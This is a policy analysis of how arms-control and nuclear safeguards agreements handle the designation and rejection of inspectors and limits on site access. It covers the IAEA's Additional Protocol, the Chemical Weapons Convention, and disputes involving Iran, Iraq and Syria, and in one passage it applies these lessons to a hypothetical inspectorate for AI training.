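Article 11 of the Additional Protocol reverses the rule on silence. The Director General notifies the state that the Board has approved an official as a safeguards inspector. Unless the state rejects that person within three months of receiving the notice, the inspector counts as designated. The state can still refuse without explanation, or later ask for the designation to be withdrawn. Where the protocol conflicts with the older safeguards agreement, the protocol prevails. By June 2023, 141 states had an additional protocol in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2023).

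The new procedure may be slower than the old one for a state that replies. Suppose the agency sends a notice by registered mail on 1 January. Under Article 11, the state counts as having received it seven days later, on 8 January, and has until 8 April to object. Article 12 then gives the state one month to issue a visa after the agency requests one. If the agency makes that request on 8 April, the inspector may have to wait until 8 May. Under INFCIRC/153, the state would have had to answer by the end of January. The new procedure helps with states that don't reply, because the old one has no end date for them. The seven-day rule also prevents a state from delaying the deadline by claiming that the letter never arrived.

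Article 12 replaces "as quickly as possible" with definite terms. If an inspector needs a visa, it must be valid for at least a year and allow repeated entry, and the state must renew it for as long as the designation lasts. These terms matter most for short-notice inspections, because applying for a visa before each trip would warn the host that an inspector was coming.

*Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) reproduces the opening draft from the 1996 negotiations on the protocol. The draft already treated a state's silence as acceptance, but it gave states only two months to object. The final text gives them three and adds a rule on when a notice counts as received, so the agency can be certain when the period starts.

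Less is documented about why they accepted the change. The second volume of the *Review* has chapters on twelve major issues in the talks, including managed access, advance notice and the protection of information, but none on designation. The agency's staff had presented simpler designation, along with remote monitoring and closer cooperation with national authorities, as a way to make better use of the existing system. They recognised that simpler designation needed new legal authority. They also noted that unannounced inspections required long-term or multiple-entry visas, or entry without a visa. They believed that INFCIRC/153 already allowed them to ask for such visas, but the final protocol made states' duty to grant them explicit.

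The most likely explanation is that states saw the new default as an administrative convenience and gave up little by accepting it, because they kept the right to refuse. They argued much harder about where inspectors could go. In the first volume of the history, Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010) recount that Germany worried in 1993 about the agency looking like an "international police force". Brazil complained in 1995 that one of its installations bought equipment from at least a hundred private companies, all of which might become subject to inspection.

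States also had broader reasons to accept the package that included the designation rule. Rosenthal and colleagues attribute the protocol's success partly to alarm about Iraq and North Korea, and partly to the willingness of the five recognised nuclear powers to accept some of the new measures themselves. The IAEA recorded in *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1996) that sixty-one states attended the first round of drafting in July 1996. The Board's chairman had asked for a balance between the agency's need for information and access and each state's legitimate interests. Giving states a right to refuse inspectors, which lapsed if they did not use it, was an easy compromise of that kind.

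### No late objections to chemical weapons inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, concluded a few years before the protocol, goes further in one important respect. Under Part II of its Verification Annex, the OPCW's Technical Secretariat sends every member state a list of inspectors with their names, nationalities, ranks, qualifications and experience. A state has 30 days from acknowledging the list to reject anyone on it in writing, and need not give a reason. Inspectors it does not reject count as designated, and the secretariat proposes further names as necessary.

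A state may also object later to an inspector it has accepted, but the objection takes effect only 30 days after the secretariat receives it. Once the secretariat has notified a state of an inspection, the state may not seek to remove anyone named to the team, so it cannot delay the inspection by objecting to an inspector. INFCIRC/153 and the Additional Protocol have no equivalent rule.

The convention's deadline for objecting to the first list still has a small weakness. The 30 days run from the state's acknowledgement of receipt, not from the day the secretariat sends the list. A state must acknowledge the list immediately, but one that failed to do so could claim that its time to object had not begun. The Additional Protocol's seven-day rule is better on this point.

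OPCW member states must accept enough inspectors to allow for availability and rotation. If the Director-General believes that refusals prevent this or otherwise hamper the secretariat's work, he must refer the matter to the 41-member Executive Council. This is stricter than the IAEA's 1960 rule, which let the agency's head choose whether to refer a refusal. It is also broader, because it would cover a state that accepts plenty of inspectors but hampers the work by refusing the few with a rare skill.

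The convention separately addresses the fear that an accusing state will use an inspection to spy. In a challenge inspection, which the accusing state requests, the team may not include nationals of that state or of the inspected state. The accusing state may send an observer only if the inspected state agrees. The inspected state should normally accept the proposed observer, and if it refuses, the inspectors record the refusal in their final report.

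The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 largely copies these arrangements. Member states would nominate inspectors, and the head of the treaty's secretariat would nominate those from the secretariat's own staff. The treaty has never entered into force, so nobody has tested its rules in a real inspection.

### Rivals, Iran and Iraq

When two states inspect each other, every inspector comes from the rival state. Under New START, the US-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons in force from 2011 to February 2026, each side gave the other a list of its inspectors to review. There was no independent director to propose a neutral substitute, and disputes went to a joint commission in which neither side could outvote the other. But each side wanted its own inspectors admitted, which gave it a reason not to object needlessly to the other's.

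The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran kept the IAEA's procedures for designating inspectors and added a target for their number. Iran undertook to raise the number of designated inspectors to between 130 and 150 within nine months of the deal's implementation and to issue long-term visas. It also agreed to "generally allow" inspectors from countries with which it had diplomatic relations, consistent with its own laws. This left out Americans, although the United States had negotiated the deal. Washington evidently preferred a large inspectorate without Americans to a smaller one or longer negotiations. Iran also applied the Additional Protocol provisionally from the deal's implementation until February 2021, so during that period it was taken to have accepted an inspector if it did not object.

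After the Gulf War, Iraq had no right to approve individual inspectors and no period in which to object to them. The Security Council created UNSCOM by a binding resolution, and the UN's arrangements with Iraq gave its staff freedom of entry and exit. Iraq still tried to exclude Americans, which brought it into conflict with the Security Council as well as the inspectorate. In 2002, the Council explicitly stated in Resolution 1441 that UNMOVIC, UNSCOM's successor, and the IAEA would choose the members of their own teams.

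| Rules | Who proposes inspectors | Time to object | Effect of silence | Reason required? | Objection after an inspection is announced | Remedy for abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INFCIRC/153 | IAEA Director General | 30 days to reply; objection possible at any later time | No acceptance | No | Not ruled out | Referral to IAEA Board |
| Additional Protocol | IAEA Director General, after Board approval | Three months; withdrawal possible later | Acceptance | No | Not ruled out | IAEA Board, under the safeguards agreement |
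| Chemical Weapons Convention | OPCW Technical Secretariat | 30 days from acknowledging the list; later objections take effect after 30 days | Acceptance | No | Forbidden | Referral to Executive Council |
| Test-ban treaty (not in force) | Member states; Director-General for secretariat staff | As in the Chemical Weapons Convention | Acceptance | No | Forbidden | Referral to Executive Council |
| 2015 Iran deal | IAEA | As in the Additional Protocol, while Iran applied it | Acceptance, on the same condition | No | Not ruled out | Joint Commission, then Security Council |
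| UN inspections of Iraq | The inspectorates chose their own teams | None | None | Iraq had no right to object | No right to object | Security Council |

### Refusing a nationality or a skill

Of the rules in the table, only the UN's rules for Iraq forbid a state to refuse every inspector from a particular country. Under the others, a host that fears a rival's intelligence service can exclude that rival's nationals and still comply, as long as the inspectorate can staff its visits from elsewhere. Losing those inspectors may matter little to a large inspectorate with many nationalities, but it would be serious if most of the people who understood the equipment came from two or three countries, as could easily happen with advanced AI.

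The wording of the remedy affects how easily an inspectorate can challenge selective refusals. Suppose an AI inspectorate has 60 inspectors, of whom six have trained large models themselves and could recognise a disguised training run. A host refuses those six and accepts the other 54. Visits still go ahead on time with full teams, so the host can argue that it passes the test in INFCIRC/153, which is whether refusals impede inspections. The director would have a stronger case under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose test is whether refusals hamper the inspectorate's tasks. Neither test mentions expertise, and a minimum number of inspectors like the one in the Iran deal would not help, because the host would have met it.

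## What happened when states rejected inspectors?

In January 2007, Iran barred 38 IAEA inspectors, and the agency said it could manage without them. In September 2023, Iran removed a smaller group that included some of the agency's leading experts on uranium enrichment, and the agency's head said the loss severely affected inspections. Iran had a legal right to refuse inspectors both times. Iraq in the 1990s and Syria from 2021 also kept inspectors out, although they had no such right.

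### Iran and the 38 inspectors, 2007

The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran in December 2006 because Iran would not stop enriching uranium. In a letter the IAEA received on 17 January 2007, Iran objected to 38 inspectors it had already accepted. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and Relevant Provisions of Security Council* (2007), Iran also rejected ten people proposed as replacements for staff who had left, for a total of 48.

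Iran openly treated the ban as retaliation for the sanctions. Its parliament had demanded a response to them, and Reuters' *Iran bars 38 UN atomic inspectors* quoted an Iranian news agency calling the ban a "first step" in limiting cooperation. Iran Watch's *Iran Bans 38 IAEA Inspectors from Nations in Support of UNSC Resolution* (2007) reports that an Iranian diplomat said inspectors from the countries behind the sanctions would stay out until those countries made a "U-turn". *Two Can Play at This Game* (Lewis, 2007) lists the 38 as French, British, German and Canadian. Russia and China had also voted for the sanctions, but Lewis does not list their nationals, so Iran seems to have singled out the governments it thought most hostile.

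The agency described its loss in mild terms, telling Iran that the decision would mean "diminished operational flexibility and less efficient use of resources". It also said that the ban would not handicap its monitoring of the plant where Iran planned to enrich uranium on an industrial scale, according to Oneindia's *Iran bars entry to 38 UN nuclear inspectors* (2007). Sources at the agency told the German Press Agency that 150 designated inspectors remained (OpEdNews, 2007). But the ban came while Iran was also refusing remote monitoring at that plant, and the agency had agreed to rely on frequent visits for the time being.

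The IAEA expressed regret and asked Iran to reconsider, but had received no reply by late February. Its Board was also reviewing the agency's technical aid to Iran, though not as a penalty for the ban, since by Lewis's account the Board had asked for explanations the previous November. The ban lasted for years. In September 2010 Yukiya Amano, by then the agency's head, was still asking Iran to reconsider it, according to Kyodo News' *IAEA chief calls on Iran to reconsider rejection of inspectors* (2010).

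### Two inspectors and a disputed report, 2010

By then Iran had rejected two more inspectors, both of whom had recently worked in the country. This time it objected to what the inspectors had reported. The IAEA's *Inspectors in Iran* (2010) confirms that the agency received Iran's letter on 10 June 2010.

According to Crail (2010) in *IAEA, Iran Clash on Inspections Report*, inspectors visiting in January were told that a laboratory was researching pyroprocessing, a technique for producing uranium metal that could be useful in making weapons. When they returned in April, the equipment was gone. Amano included this in his 31 May report. Iran called the statements false and denied doing such work or moving any equipment. The agency stood by its report and its inspectors.

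Iran had barred only two inspectors, but they knew its sensitive facilities. Amano told the Board that Iran's repeated objections to inspectors with such experience hampered inspections, and he warned reporters that it would be "problematic" if the objections continued unchecked, according to AFP's *UN atomic watchdog chief regrets Iran's ban on inspectors* (2010). Iran's ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, replied that Iran had accepted 150 inspectors and that only about ten of them were usually in the country at once.

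At the Board's September meeting, the United States invoked the clause on "repeated refusal", which lets the Board act if refusals impede inspections. The American ambassador, Glyn Davies, said it was unprecedented for a state to ban inspectors "because they report accurately". France, Germany and the United Kingdom accused Iran of trying to intimidate the agency. The Non-Aligned Movement, which spoke for 118 developing countries including Iran, answered that a state need not justify its objections.

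The lawyers who commented doubted that the agency could force Iran to back down. A former IAEA safeguards official told Crail that an arbitration tribunal would probably not find that Iran had broken its agreement. In *Inspector Designations* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010), Andreas Persbo noted that the agency's latest report came close to the wording of the clause but did not clearly ask the Board to consider the matter. He thought that even if the Board considered it, the Board could do little more than call on Iran to accept the inspectors "without delay". Iran kept the two inspectors out, and no penalty followed.

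### An alarm at Natanz, 2019

On 28 October 2019 an inspector set off an alarm at the gate of the Natanz enrichment plant. Iran refused her entry and then cancelled her accreditation. It said it had feared she was carrying "suspicious material", according to the BBC's *Iran cancels accreditation of IAEA nuclear inspector* (2019). SpaceWar reported that the detector was designed to find explosives containing nitrates, and that Iran's ambassador said she had "sneaked out" to the bathroom while waiting for a fuller search. Iran's atomic energy organisation did not say whether guards had found anything on her. Nitrates are also common in fertiliser, so the alarm alone would not prove that she was carrying explosives.

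The IAEA disagreed with Iran's account and said that Iran had also briefly prevented the inspector from leaving the country. According to SpaceWar, Cornel Feruta, the agency's acting head, told the Board that this was "not acceptable". His objection did not depend on whether Iran had good reason to stop her at the gate, because a state's right to reject an inspector does not include a right to detain her.

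The News Tribune reported that the American envoy, Jackie Wolcott, demanded consequences, while the agency promised to consult Iran to clarify what had happened. Iran does not appear to have faced any penalty. The agency lost one inspector, but the incident may also have made her colleagues more nervous about going to Iran, which a count of lost inspectors would not show.

### The enrichment experts, 2023

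On 16 September 2023, Iran withdrew the designations of several inspectors, having recently removed another. IAEA Director General Grossi (2023) said in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* that they had "unique knowledge in enrichment technology" and had done essential work at Iran's enrichment plants. Iran had now removed about a third of the small core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country, but a much smaller share of all the inspectors it had accepted.

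Grossi accepted that the step was "formally permitted" but condemned it as "disproportionate and unprecedented". Iran had barred 38 people in 2007, so the step was not unprecedented in size. Grossi's statement did not give the exact number of inspectors or their nationalities. Press reports at the time, citing a diplomat, said there were eight, all French or German.

Iran again gave a political reason. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Nasser Kanaani, said the United States, Britain, France and Germany had abused the Board "for their political purposes", according to Nuclear Engineering International. The four had initiated a statement pressing Iran to resolve outstanding questions about its nuclear programme, and the three European countries had said they would keep sanctions due to expire the next month.

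When the IAEA Board met in November 2023, Director General Grossi said Iran's barring of inspectors was a serious blow to the agency's work (Reuters, *Iran's barring of inspectors is serious blow to IAEA's work, Grossi says*, 2023). The Board took no action against Iran at that meeting (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*), but in June 2024 it called on Iran to reverse the withdrawals. That month Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, told Grossi that Iran's position "will remain as it is".

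The agency then tried to get replacements, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). When Grossi visited Tehran in November 2024, Iran tentatively agreed to consider four additional experienced inspectors. A week later the Board passed another resolution critical of Iran. The agency formally proposed the four on 12 December, and Iran rejected them on 16 December, blaming developments before the Board's meeting. Iran had used access for skilled inspectors as leverage in a wider dispute.

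Iran had not reversed the 2023 withdrawals by late February 2025, and there is no public sign that it has readmitted any of the group since. On 3 June 2025 it was still defending its decision. Ten days later Israel attacked Iran, and by the end of the month the agency had pulled out all its inspectors for their safety. Since then, the dispute has mainly been about whether Iran will let inspectors into its sites at all. In the quarter before the Board met in November 2026, inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*).

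### Iraq and the American inspectors, 1997–98

Iraq openly objected to the nationality of inspectors from UNSCOM, the UN commission that was disarming it. On 29 October 1997 it ordered the American members of the inspection teams to leave within a week. Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz complained that the work was slow, according to IPS's *IRAQ* (1997). A UN embargo would remain until UNSCOM confirmed that Iraq had disarmed. Earlier that month UNSCOM had found that Iraq was still concealing information, and the Security Council had threatened travel bans. The Acronym Institute noted that Iraq attributed both to American and British spite.

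Iraqi officials began enforcing the order the next day by turning back three Americans who had landed at an airfield near Baghdad. From 3 November, Iraq also barred American inspectors from the sites they had come to inspect, according to a United Nations (1997) account of letters from UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler. On 12 November the Security Council condemned Iraq and imposed a travel ban on the officials responsible. The next day Iraq expelled the remaining Americans, who numbered six according to the Institute for Palestine Studies' *Thursday, November 13, 1997*.

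Butler withdrew most of UNSCOM's staff and left a skeleton team to look after its premises and equipment, according to the United Nations' *UNSCOM* chronology. He could have carried on with inspectors of other nationalities. Withdrawing prevented Iraq from choosing who inspected it, but for a time there were almost no inspectors. During the dispute, Iraq admitted that it had moved dual-use equipment monitored by UNSCOM, according to the UN Security Council. Russian diplomacy defused the crisis, and the inspectors, including Americans, returned later in November.

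The next dispute was over a team leader, the American Scott Ritter. The *Los Angeles Times*' *An Escalation of Tensions* records that Iraq blocked his team on 13 January 1998. Iraq said the team had too many Americans and Britons, and accused Ritter of spying. Its fear of espionage had some basis, because UNSCOM had links with Western intelligence services. In February, as the United States sent more aircraft and marines to the region, Iraq offered to open eight presidential buildings to inspectors appointed by UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan. Iraq was again trying to influence who the inspectors were as well as where they went. After Annan negotiated an agreement with Baghdad, Ritter led inspections in Iraq again in March, before resigning that August.

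Iraq may have selected inspectors by nationality much earlier, when it did have the right to refuse them. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, Roger Richter, a former IAEA inspector and a critic of the agency's methods, told a US Senate committee that Iraq had accepted inspectors of only a few nationalities, mainly from the Soviet bloc. His claim is plausible because Iraq could have done this without breaking any rule, but it remains an allegation.

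### Syria's visa refusal, 2021

From the spring of 2021, Syria refused to issue a visa to the lead technical expert of the OPCW team that was trying to resolve gaps in Syria's chemical weapons declaration. Syria argued that one person's absence should not hold up the rest of the team.

The OPCW refused to let Syria choose the team's members, much as Butler had in Iraq. Formal consultations in Damascus stopped for more than two years, during which the OPCW sent written questions and a smaller mission. A 2013 Security Council resolution had required Syria to accept the personnel the OPCW designated. But the Council, where Russia could veto any measure against Syria, imposed no penalty for the visa refusal. After the Syrian government fell in December 2024, the new authorities allowed OPCW teams to work in the country.

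### Nationality, expertise and substitutes

| Dispute | Apparent reason for choosing these people | Did inspections continue without them? | Penalty for the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 2007 | Nationality | Yes | None |
| Iran, 2010 | What they had reported | Yes | None |
| Iran, 2019 | Alleged security risk | Yes | None known |
| Iran, 2023 | Expertise, nationality or both | Yes | None; the Board asked Iran to reverse it |
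| Iraq, 1997 | Nationality | Mostly stopped | Travel ban on officials |
| Iraq, 1998 | Nationality and the team's leader | The blocked team could not work | None specific to the refusal |
| Syria, from 2021 | One expert | In reduced form | None |

If the press reports about 2023 are right, Iran may have rejected the inspectors because of their French and German passports, their knowledge of enrichment, or both. Whatever the motive, the agency lost their skills.

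The number of inspectors a state rejects is a poor guide to the damage to inspections. In 2007 Iran removed about a fifth of the IAEA inspectors designated to work there, assuming 150 remained, and the IAEA complained of reduced flexibility. In 2010 Iran removed about 1%, and the IAEA said this hampered inspections. However, both assessments are the IAEA's own, and its relations with Iran had worsened between 2007 and 2010. It also had an interest in stressing the damage if it wanted the inspectors back.

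Substitutes kept the visits going, but they may not have replaced the experience the agency lost. An inspector who has visited an enrichment plant for years may notice a change that a newcomer would miss. The four experienced inspectors whom Iran rejected in December 2024 could have partly made up for the loss of 2023. But that same month, Iran agreed to more frequent and intensive checks at its Fordow enrichment plant, which the agency then carried out with the inspectors it had left. No published evidence shows what, if anything, those inspectors missed. Counting visits would not reveal it, which would complicate any dispute over whether refusals had impeded inspections.

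Unlike the IAEA, Butler and the OPCW declined to work without the excluded people. This denied the host any say over their teams, but it also meant they gathered less information. That can suit a cheating state, which wants the inspections to stop anyway. Declining to work makes more sense when the host badly needs the inspectors' approval, as Iraq did to escape the embargo, or when other governments are ready to apply pressure.

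Iran has also used visas to keep inspectors out. Reuters reported that it temporarily denied them to some inspectors in 2006. In September 2023, a group of states complained to the Board about both visa denials and withdrawn designations in a *Joint Statement* from the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Unlike a formal objection, a delayed visa does not oblige the agency to propose someone else, and it would make it harder for the agency to show that the state had refused anyone.

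### The rejecting states' case

Iran's legal case is strong. In 2007, an Iranian government spokesman called screening inspectors a legitimate right of all governments, according to Iran Watch's *After Banning 38 IAEA Inspectors from Entering the Country* (2007). In June 2025, Iran described the power as a "sovereign prerogative" in a statement the IAEA circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran argued that removing a few inspectors mattered little when it had accepted so many, and said it was ready to accept new ones. That offer is less convincing because Iran had turned down four experienced inspectors six months earlier.

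A state may also have a real complaint about a particular person. In 2007 the Iranian diplomat accused a Belgian inspector of passing confidential information to other countries and the media. If the accusation was true, it would have been a good reason to exclude him, and a state that could not exclude a suspected leaker would be less willing to accept inspections. Persbo thought Iran refused inspectors in 2010 to make the agency stop leaks of its reports to the press. He found Iran's irritation understandable but noted that the objections had little to do with the inspectors themselves.

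The 2010 objection is the most worrying for inspectors, whoever was right about the laboratory. An inspector who knows that an unwelcome report could end their work in a country has a reason to soften it. A state can therefore influence the remaining inspectors by removing a few. But if an inspectorate could overrule every objection from an accused state, it could force that state to accept an inspector who really was biased.

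The right to reject inspectors exists so that states can keep out people they have reason to distrust. Using it to retaliate for political pressure fits that purpose less well. The inspectors Iran barred in 2007 had not written the sanctions resolution. From Iran's point of view, though, governments were already using the agency's Board against it, and rejecting their nationals was a response the agreement allowed, and one that did not end inspections.

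### Why there was no penalty

None of these disputes is known to have led to a penalty under the IAEA's clause on repeated refusal. The United States invoked the clause in 2010 without success. In 2024 the Board asked Iran to reverse the withdrawals, roughly as Persbo had predicted fourteen years earlier, and Iran ignored the request. The Board did find Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement on 12 June 2025, but for failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026).

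The Security Council penalized Iraq in 1997 for expelling Americans sent by UNSCOM. Iraq had a binding duty to admit anyone UNSCOM sent, so the Council did not have to prove that the Americans were essential, though it did say that their expulsion had "prevented the Special Commission from discharging its responsibilities" (United Nations, 1997). Syria also had a binding duty but was not punished, so a clear rule isn't enough if Council members protect the host.

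These disputes are probably not typical, because inspectorates rarely publish refusals that nobody contests. According to OpEdNews, an IAEA spokeswoman said in 2007 that the details of designation were confidential between the agency and the state, and sources at the agency said other countries had also occasionally withdrawn designations. Most such cases may be harmless because the agency soon sends an acceptable substitute. But some serious cases may never become public, because an agency that expects a state to refuse its best expert may not propose that person.

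## How far may a state limit access to a site?

Most inspection agreements let the host close some places to inspectors and cover equipment in others, as long as the inspectors can still make the checks they came for. They differ on how much notice the host gets and who decides whether its restrictions go too far. Under the IAEA's Additional Protocol, the agency decides which checks it needs, whereas under the nuclear test-ban treaty, the host makes the final decision on access.

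### Routine inspections of declared plants

The IAEA's model agreement, INFCIRC/153, gives inspectors wide access only at the start. While they check a state's first report on its nuclear material, paragraph 76 lets them go anywhere the report or a related inspection indicates that material is present. The state and the agency then agree on "strategic points" in each plant, such as the places where operators weigh or sample the material. After that, routine inspections cover only the strategic points and the plant's records, so an inspector on a routine visit has no right to open a locked door beside a strategic point.

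The agreement also limits inspectors' time. It allows at most one routine inspection a year at a plant that holds or handles very little nuclear material. For each reactor, it allows one-sixth of a person-year, which is 50 days of one inspector's time because a person-year is defined as 300 days.

Rosenthal and colleagues point out that a state with a secret manufacturing process can ask for a separate accounting area around it. Inspectors can then measure what enters and leaves the area without watching the process. The state can also keep sensitive plant drawings on its own premises and require the agency's staff to read them there.

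Paragraph 76 lets the state restrict access further in "unusual circumstances". The state judges whether circumstances are unusual, but it must promptly agree with the agency on how inspectors will do their job under the new limits. The Director General reports each arrangement to the Board of Governors, so a state could not do this repeatedly without the Board knowing.

Under paragraph 83, the agency gives at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, or at a sealed store of such material. Other plants, including reactors, get a week's notice. Paragraph 84 allows the agency to make some routine inspections, chosen at random, without notice.

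According to the IAEA's 2014 guide for states, some national laws require an official to be present at every inspection, which makes unannounced inspections difficult if the nearest official is hours away. Several states have changed their laws to make these inspections easier, and at some plants an employee stands in until the official arrives. Paragraph 89 forbids escorts to delay inspectors, so a late escort is a weak reason to keep a team waiting at the gate.

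The agency widely uses short-notice random inspections at fuel factories. The operator reports movements of material, normally every day and often through a secure electronic mailbox, and keeps the reported items on site for one to three working days. Inspectors may arrive during that time to check the items. The operator files each report before it knows whether anyone will check it, so it cannot tailor the report to an inspection.

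### Special inspections need the host's cooperation

When routine access is not enough, the agency can seek a special inspection. Paragraph 73 allows one if the state has reported something unusual, such as a possible loss of material, or if the agency considers the state's information inadequate. It can add to the normal number of visits or take inspectors beyond the strategic points.

Paragraph 77 requires the agency to consult the state before sending a team, and the agency may then obtain additional access "in agreement with the State". If the state disagrees, the Board or arbitrators settle the dispute, and the Board can demand urgent action in the meantime. The model agreement sets no deadline for these steps, and it gives the Board no means of forcing access if the state still refuses, as North Korea did in 1993.

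### Access at a day's or two hours' notice

The Additional Protocol gives inspectors quicker access to more places. Under what it calls complementary access, they can visit any building on a nuclear site and other places the state has declared, such as uranium mines. Article 4, as quoted in Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *The Inquisitive Inspector*, does not let the agency "mechanistically or systematically" check a state's declarations, so inspectors must be selective.

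The agency can also name a place that the state has not declared, but inspectors can do less there. At first they may only take environmental samples, for example by wiping surfaces with cotton cloths to pick up traces of nuclear material. If the samples do not settle the question, the inspectors may look around and measure radiation. They need the state's agreement to use any other method.

The normal notice for complementary access is at least 24 hours. If inspectors are already on a nuclear site for another inspection, they can ask to see any other building there at two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. The agency must give its reasons in writing and list what the inspectors intend to do. In one case in the agency's guide, inspectors visiting a research reactor to check its design gave two hours' notice on the second day. They then inspected buildings for treating and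 storing waste, where they planned to take photographs and interview staff.

Governments argued over these periods in 1996 and 1997. Egypt and Syria wanted at least 48 hours' notice everywhere, and Algeria wanted 36. The IAEA's staff had first proposed no notice for places on a site that inspectors were already visiting. They argued, for example, that an inspector who asks what is behind a door in a control room should not have to wait a day to find out. In field trials, inspectors had reached such places within 15 minutes in 34 of 35 cases. The trials showed that quick access was feasible, but the host states had volunteered, so the results are weak evidence of how a host with something to hide would respond.

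Distance and staffing can slow inspectors down too. The guide describes a uranium mine more than 100 kilometres from the nearest town, which inspectors reach by chartered plane, usually after giving more than 24 hours' notice. In another case, the agency notified a state late in the day that it wanted to visit a closed power station, but all the staff had gone home.

### What managed access may hide

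Article 7 of the Additional Protocol entitles a state to managed access to prevent the spread of information that would help others make nuclear weapons, to meet safety or physical protection requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. The state might, for example, choose the inspectors' route through a building or cover a machine. At one site, security staff accompany the inspectors, help them take photographs that avoid sensitive objects, and review the pictures afterwards.

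The negotiators refused to protect two broader categories, "classified" information and "national security". Germany had asked for protection of classified information, but the Netherlands objected that a state could then classify whatever it wanted. Australia suggested adding national security but later had doubts, because governments could interpret the phrase differently. Germany mainly wanted to keep centrifuge designs secret, which the wording on weapons-related information allowed.

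The state decides which details fall into the three protected categories, and the agency cannot rule that a claimed commercial secret is worthless. But managed access must not prevent the agency from doing what is necessary to give "credible assurance" that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities. Greece wanted the text to specify that the agency would judge what was necessary. The chairman thought this unnecessary because everyone already understood it that way, and Rosenthal and colleagues consider the record clear on the point. A state could still dispute it on the grounds that the article does not say so.

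So a host can cover a machine if inspectors can answer their question by taking samples around it. Otherwise, the host must uncover the machine or offer another way to answer it. Separately, under Article 5, a state that cannot provide access to certain places away from its nuclear sites must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means. For an undeclared location, those means may include access to neighbouring ground.

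The two-hour rule leaves little time to arrange any of this. The protocol allows but does not require a state to tell the agency in advance where it expects to need managed access. States did so without difficulty in the field trials, but South Africa thought it impractical to keep such a list up to date for every building. The negotiating record does not explain how the two sides should agree on covers and routes in two hours if they have not discussed them before.

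### Surprise visits to the centrifuge halls

Uranium enrichment is the closest technical precedent for inspecting a plant with industrial secrets. A gas centrifuge plant passes uranium, in the form of a gas, through groups of fast-spinning machines called cascades. A plant that makes fuel for power stations could also make uranium for bombs if its operator rearranged the cascades. Inspectors therefore wanted to see inside the cascade halls, but a visitor with enough technical knowledge might learn how to build the centrifuges by looking at them.

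In November 1980, the six countries or groups that then held gas centrifuge technology set up the Hexapartite Safeguards Project with the inspectorates of the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear authority. According to Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, they wanted effective and credible safeguards that would protect sensitive information and burden the operator as little as possible.

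The American contribution, *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (Gordon, Stewart and colleagues, 1981), began with what inspectors might find inside the halls of a plant planned at Portsmouth, Ohio: undeclared equipment for feeding in or drawing off uranium, hidden stores of uranium, altered pipework, or highly enriched uranium. Gordon and colleagues then considered 290 combinations of instruments, locations and aims, judged 84 practicable, and reduced these to an example list of ten strategies.

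Gordon and colleagues also considered keeping inspectors out of the halls by having plant staff carry sealed radiation detectors through them. The inspector would still need to know exactly where each detector was and whether the staff were using it properly. Gordon and colleagues called this the most technologically difficult option and doubted that it was practicable. They considered such substitutes only for radiation measurements, and still relied on direct visual checks of the equipment.

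On 4 February 1983 the project settled on "limited frequency unannounced access". Inspectors would do much of their work outside the cascade halls and enter them without warning a limited number of times. According to *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*, inspectors in the halls would use a yes-or-no test of whether the gas in the pipes was enriched to less than 20%, the upper limit for low-enriched uranium. They did not need a more exact figure to rule out highly enriched uranium.

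Inspectors need fewer visits if the visits are unannounced. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors enter on six random days a year, and that an operator would need 30 days to rearrange the pipes, make the forbidden uranium and put everything back. The chance that at least one visit falls within those 30 days is about 40%, and with twelve visits it rises to about 64%. If inspectors had to announce each visit, and the operator could restore the pipes within the notice period, they might catch nothing even with twelve visits.

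Limiting the number of visits protected the centrifuge designs by giving inspectors fewer chances to study the machines. The approach was also meant to apply equally to every holder of the technology, so no company would have to reveal more than its competitors. This made the approach easier for rivals to accept. It suited the plants of its day, but *Effectiveness safeguards centrifuge enrichment plant*, a 1990 paper, called for further study before anyone applied it to much larger plants, which could enrich more uranium and would hold more secrets.

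### Brazil's covered centrifuges

In 2004, Brazil refused to remove panels that hid the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant from IAEA inspectors. It said it was protecting a design developed by its navy, but some outsiders suspected that the panels hid technology acquired abroad. Brazil had not accepted the Additional Protocol, so the agency had to rely on its older rights of access.

The two sides reached a compromise that November. The panels stayed, so inspectors could not tell who had designed the centrifuges, but they could see the pipes and valves that led to and from the machines. This let them check how the centrifuges were connected and measure the uranium passing between them, which is most of what an inspector needs to establish that a declared plant is making only what the state has declared.

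If the suspicion about foreign technology was right, the compromise protected Brazil from embarrassment as well as from industrial spying. Verification continued. Nuclear Engineering International's *Inspection innovation* reports that inspectors later made routine and unannounced visits to Brazil's centrifuge plants and took samples from process lines and cylinders to verify enrichment.

Covering the centrifuges worked because uranium has to pass through pipes that inspectors can see and sample. It would have worked poorly if the inspectors had needed to count the centrifuges or identify their makers.

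### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member state, and the accused state may not refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if at least three-quarters of its 41 members (31) vote to do so within 12 hours of receiving the request, because they consider it frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.

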